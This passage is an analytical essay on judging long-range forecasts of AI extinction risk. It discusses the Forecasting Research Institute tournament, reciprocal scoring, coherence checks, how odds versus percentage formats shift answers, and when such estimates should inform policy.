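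This result gives no reason to prefer either side, but it doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant. With 169 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, which pulls the correlation towards zero. If a third of the variation in measured accuracy came from lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.25 would be measured as about 0.14.

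Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. They suggest that people look for evidence confirming their views when feedback is less likely to embarrass them. That may be right, but people who expected AI to become dangerous only after several decades would show the same pattern.

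### Questions that would change the forecast

Another approach is to find short-term questions whose answers bear on the long-term dispute. Morris (2023), writing with the Forecasting Research Institute in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, notes that experts and superforecasters often agreed on the tournament's short-term questions while disagreeing strongly about extinction. If both groups expect the same results in 2030, those results can't be used to tell which group is right about 2100.

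Superforecasters and experts disagreed on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, giving it a 1% and a 9% chance respectively. The likelihood ratio would be 9 in the experts' favour if he does, but only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09, in the superforecasters' favour if he doesn't. On a logarithmic scale, the smaller ratio is still about three times as much evidence as a century without extinction would provide.

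This evidence concerns the date of a technology, however, and the experts could predict that correctly but still be wrong about the danger. The answer to a useful question must therefore also change the forecast of extinction, and forecasters can say in advance by how much. Suppose someone gives extinction a 3% chance and "Yes" a 9% chance, and would raise the extinction forecast to 10% after a "Yes". A "No" should then lower it to about 2.3%, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, have to average 3%. If the forecaster would instead stay at 3% after a "No", an evaluator can detect the mistake immediately.

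The Forecasting Research Institute now asks its AI panel for some risk forecasts under specified scenarios of AI progress, which should make it easier to see how new evidence ought to change those forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, few participants changed their minds despite four months of discussion and payments for persuading others.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring scores forecasts against other people's forecasts when there is no outcome to use. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two separate teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and seek the truth, the best strategy is to do the same.

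The researchers acknowledge that this is not the only stable result. In their example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all answer 500 million after serious research, or 100 million after a quick search. They could also all answer zero, and nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. Answering zero is no longer stable if everyone expects careful research to lead to the same number and if the others know that at least one forecaster will always do that research.

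Careful forecasters can still have reason to hold back what they know. Suppose each forecaster sees the same published estimate and has private evidence that is equally reliable. The most accurate forecast weights the two equally. But a forecaster who wants to match the others' average also has to consider what the others will forecast.

1. Suppose everyone gives private evidence a weight of k.
2. One person's private evidence counts for half of their best guess about the truth, so it shifts their expectation of the others' average by only k/2.
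3. Matching the others therefore requires a weight of k/2, which equals k only if k is zero.

Everyone then repeats the published estimate. If forecasters care equally about the truth and about matching the others, they give their private evidence a weight of one third, which is still too low. The mathematical model in *Reciprocal Scoring* avoids this problem by assuming that forecasters start with no shared information. That is unrealistic for AI extinction, where several estimates are famous. titotal worries that one prominent thinker's guess can become the consensus this way even without a prize for agreement.

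Large teams that share information reduce the problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But a large team doesn't help with an error that both teams share.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 by asking 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a random draw. The table gives median errors on a standardised scale.

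| Group | Error of the median forecast | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On median forecasts, the reciprocal group did as well as the group paid for accuracy (p = 0.40) and better than the control group. It did somewhat worse across all five percentiles (p = 0.03), but that measure is hard to interpret. It adds up the squared distance from each percentile to the outcome, so it rewards people for giving the same value for all five.

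The experiment is good evidence that predicting other forecasters can motivate people as well as predicting events does, but weak evidence about forecasts of extinction. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes, so the people trying to match them were predicting forecasts that would be scored against actual outcomes. If two teams forecast extinction, neither team's forecasts would be scored that way. The quantities forecast in the experiment were also less than a month away, and none was a small probability.

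In the 2022 tournament, the people who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Lower estimates may therefore be more trustworthy, but part of the pattern may arise because people tend to assume that others think as they do. When the median is near 1%, someone who makes that assumption is wrong by about one percentage point if their own estimate is 0.01%, but by 29 points if it is 30%.

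### Coherence checks

Forecasts of related events have to be consistent with each other. Extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from all causes, and extinction by 2050 can't be more likely than extinction by 2100. An evaluator can check for consistency without waiting for any outcome.

If a set of forecasts breaks the rules of probability, there is always another set that follows them and gets a better total Brier score whatever happens. Suppose someone gives extinction from AI a 3% chance and extinction from any cause a 1% chance. Changing both forecasts to 2% improves the total score in every possible case.

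| Outcome | Total Brier score, 3% and 1% | Total Brier score, 2% and 2% |
|---|---|---|
| No extinction | 0.0010 | 0.0008 |
| Extinction from another cause | 0.9810 | 0.9608 |
| Extinction from AI | 1.9210 | 1.9208 |

Coherence checks can also reveal implausible assumptions. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction is about 18% of their median for AI catastrophe. This ratio is only a rough guide, since the medians may come from different people, but it implies that if AI killed a tenth of humanity, there would be almost a one in five chance that it went on to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Vasco Grilo, who has analysed the tournament's data, suspects that many forecasters were imagining the loss of 99% to 99.99% of the population. Falling below 5,000 requires a loss of about 99.99994%. He suggests asking about several sizes of loss between a tenth and extinction.

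However, a neutral predictor who gives 0% to every catastrophe passes all these checks. Coherence checks can show that some forecasts must be wrong, but not that a consistent set is right.

### Percentages, odds and zeros

The format of a question can matter more than who answers it. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, it gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to state their estimate as "1 in X".

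| Risk by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X", with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The second answer for AI is about 600,000 times smaller. If no extinction happens, the Brier score will separate them by only 0.0004.

titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen. People usually use percentages for chances between 1% and 99%, while "1 in X" brings lotteries to mind. But the survey changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. Readers of the institute's announcement proposed testing percentages with rare examples and odds with common ones, which would separate the two effects. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected experts and superforecasters to be less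 affected. That seems plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would be a factor of 600, far more than the eightfold gap between the two groups' medians.

Ignorance can also lead people to overestimate a risk. titotal imagines someone who knows little about volcanoes and puts the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years at 5%, because being 99% confident that it won't happen would sound arrogant. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is 700 times lower. Morris writes that people often treat a small probability as zero until someone asks them to think about the event, and then overestimate its probability.

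Morris proposes asking for comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. The institute also planned to test forecasters in simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known. These tests could show whether people can distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million, but not whether they apply that skill well to AI.

If every superforecaster rounded to the nearest whole percent, their median extinction risk of 0.38% would become zero, and the log score would be infinite if extinction happened. If they all treated 1% as the smallest acceptable answer, the median would become 1%, nearly triple the original estimate.

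In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) found that seven of 163 forecasters, six of them superforecasters, gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero. He excluded these forecasts because nobody can be infinitely confident, then converted the others to annual risks. The last column below shows what each annual risk would imply if it stayed constant until 2100.

| Average | Annual risk | Risk by 2100 |
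|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.0055% | 0.4% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
| Mean | 0.120% | 8.9% |

The median forecast implies a risk of almost exactly 1%, perhaps partly because 1% is a natural answer. The seven forecasts of zero hardly affect the median or the mean, but even one makes the geometric mean zero. Replacing them with an annual risk of one in a trillion would cut the geometric mean by more than half.

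The choice of average matters for decisions. Someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right should use the mean, which depends mostly on the highest estimates, rather than the median, which doesn't depend on how high those estimates are. But Grilo found that the choice of average changed the result by a factor of 22, much less than the spread of the forecasts, whose 95th percentile was about 489,000 times the 5th.

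### Risks that do resolve

Smaller harms, such as serious AI incidents or AI-enabled cyberattacks, happen often enough to provide some feedback. Even so, a neutral predictor, which always forecasts that nothing will happen, can lead for years. Of two constant forecasts, the one closer to the observed frequency gets the better Brier score, so the neutral predictor wins whenever incidents occur less than half as often as its rival forecasts. The expert panel's median forecast of a 62% chance of a major AI harm event by the end of 2050 is equivalent to about 3.8% a year, assuming a constant annual probability over 25 years. Even if this is exactly right, there is a 68% chance that ten years will pass without such an event, leaving the neutral predictor ahead.

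Counts of incidents give the neutral predictor less of an advantage. If incidents are independent and average m a year, a forecast of m has an expected squared error of m, and a forecast of zero has m + m². Knowing the true average therefore removes this share of the error:

m / (1 + m)

Knowing the average removes only 9% of the error when there is one incident every ten years, but 91% when there are ten a year. At the higher rate, a forecast that repeats last year's count is the stronger baseline. Evaluators also need a fixed definition of an incident and a stable reporting system, because better reporting can raise the count even if AI has become no more dangerous.

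Prediction markets already cover many other risks. An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) counted 2,821 risk-monitoring markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, with $3.8 billion in trading. It found only dozens of markets about AI, and these were about which company will have the best model on a certain date. Low prices in prediction markets are not always reassuring. In December 2021, a Kalshi market gave a 3% chance that Germany would have more than 35,000 Covid-19 cases in a particular week. Omicron arrived, and cases exceeded that number. One miss doesn't prove the price was wrong, but Kalshi's Covid-19 markets had several large misses and averaged only $8,000 in trading.

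When a miss costs more than a false alarm, the decision threshold should account for the difference. Suppose a $10 million precaution would prevent an incident that costs $1 billion. It is worthwhile if the chance of the incident is above 1%. If the true chance is 3% a year, ignoring the risk costs $30 million a year on average, three times as much as the precaution.

Even so, there is a 74% chance that ten years will pass without an incident, and the forecaster who said 0% will then seem to have saved the company $100 million. An evaluation based on a single rare risk still depends on luck, even if it counts the costs correctly. Evaluators need to pool many risks and set the threshold for each in advance.

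Estimates of the chance of a catastrophe can be very unreliable when they are extrapolated from frequent small incidents. titotal extrapolated the relationship between death toll and frequency in a data set of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and got a 3 in a billion chance of human extinction from terrorism within 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the data cover about three orders of magnitude in death toll and the extrapolation covers another seven. The slope of the relationship also varied between 1.5 and 3 over time, and changing the slope by 1 over seven orders of magnitude changes the answer by a factor of ten million. For AI, there are far fewer deaths to extrapolate from, and they come from current systems.

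### Should unscored probabilities guide policy?

One reason to use these estimates is that governments have to decide on precautions anyway. A government that refuses to pay for a precaution is acting as if the risk were below some threshold, even if it states no number. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that even a modest improvement in forecasts one to five years ahead would save a great many lives in expectation.

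titotal takes the opposite view, that the estimates are so uncertain that they confuse more than they inform. The record of long-range forecasting offers little reassurance. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that past long-range forecasts rarely stated a degree of confidence and usually couldn't be compared with a simple baseline. Other critics, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, say that a focus on speculative disasters distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Those harms have the advantage that people can measure them, but being easier to measure doesn't make a problem more important.

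Uncertainty about small probabilities could also justify more caution. Morris describes an argument that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the lower figure as the higher one. A reader replied that people are much more likely to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the reverse, so this rule would usually correct in the wrong direction. The rule would also apply to disasters that a delayed technology might have prevented, so it doesn't always favour delay.

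A more practical test is whether the decision changes across the range of credible estimates. If a precaution is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 0.1%, the superforecasters' and experts' medians both justify it. If the threshold is 1%, only one of them does. A risk of 1 in 30 million falls below both thresholds, so it matters greatly whether the effect found in the public survey also applies to experts. Until someone tests that, a single median is a poor basis for an expensive policy, though it can help justify research and cheap precautions.

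Policy also depends on a separate forecast of how much an action would reduce the risk. Karger, Monrad and colleagues recommend asking for the probability of an event as things stand, and then assuming a policy takes effect immediately. In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how 11 Covid-19 policies and two combinations of them would affect deaths in the United States. The teams converged on recommendations that the researchers think held up well in hindsight.

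The same approach could make some disputes about AI easier to settle. If superforecasters and experts both thought a safety rule would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, the reduction would be 0.038 percentage points by the superforecasters' estimate and 0.3 by the experts'. They might disagree about whether the rule was worth its cost, but they would agree that it was better than an equally expensive rule that cut the risk by a twentieth.
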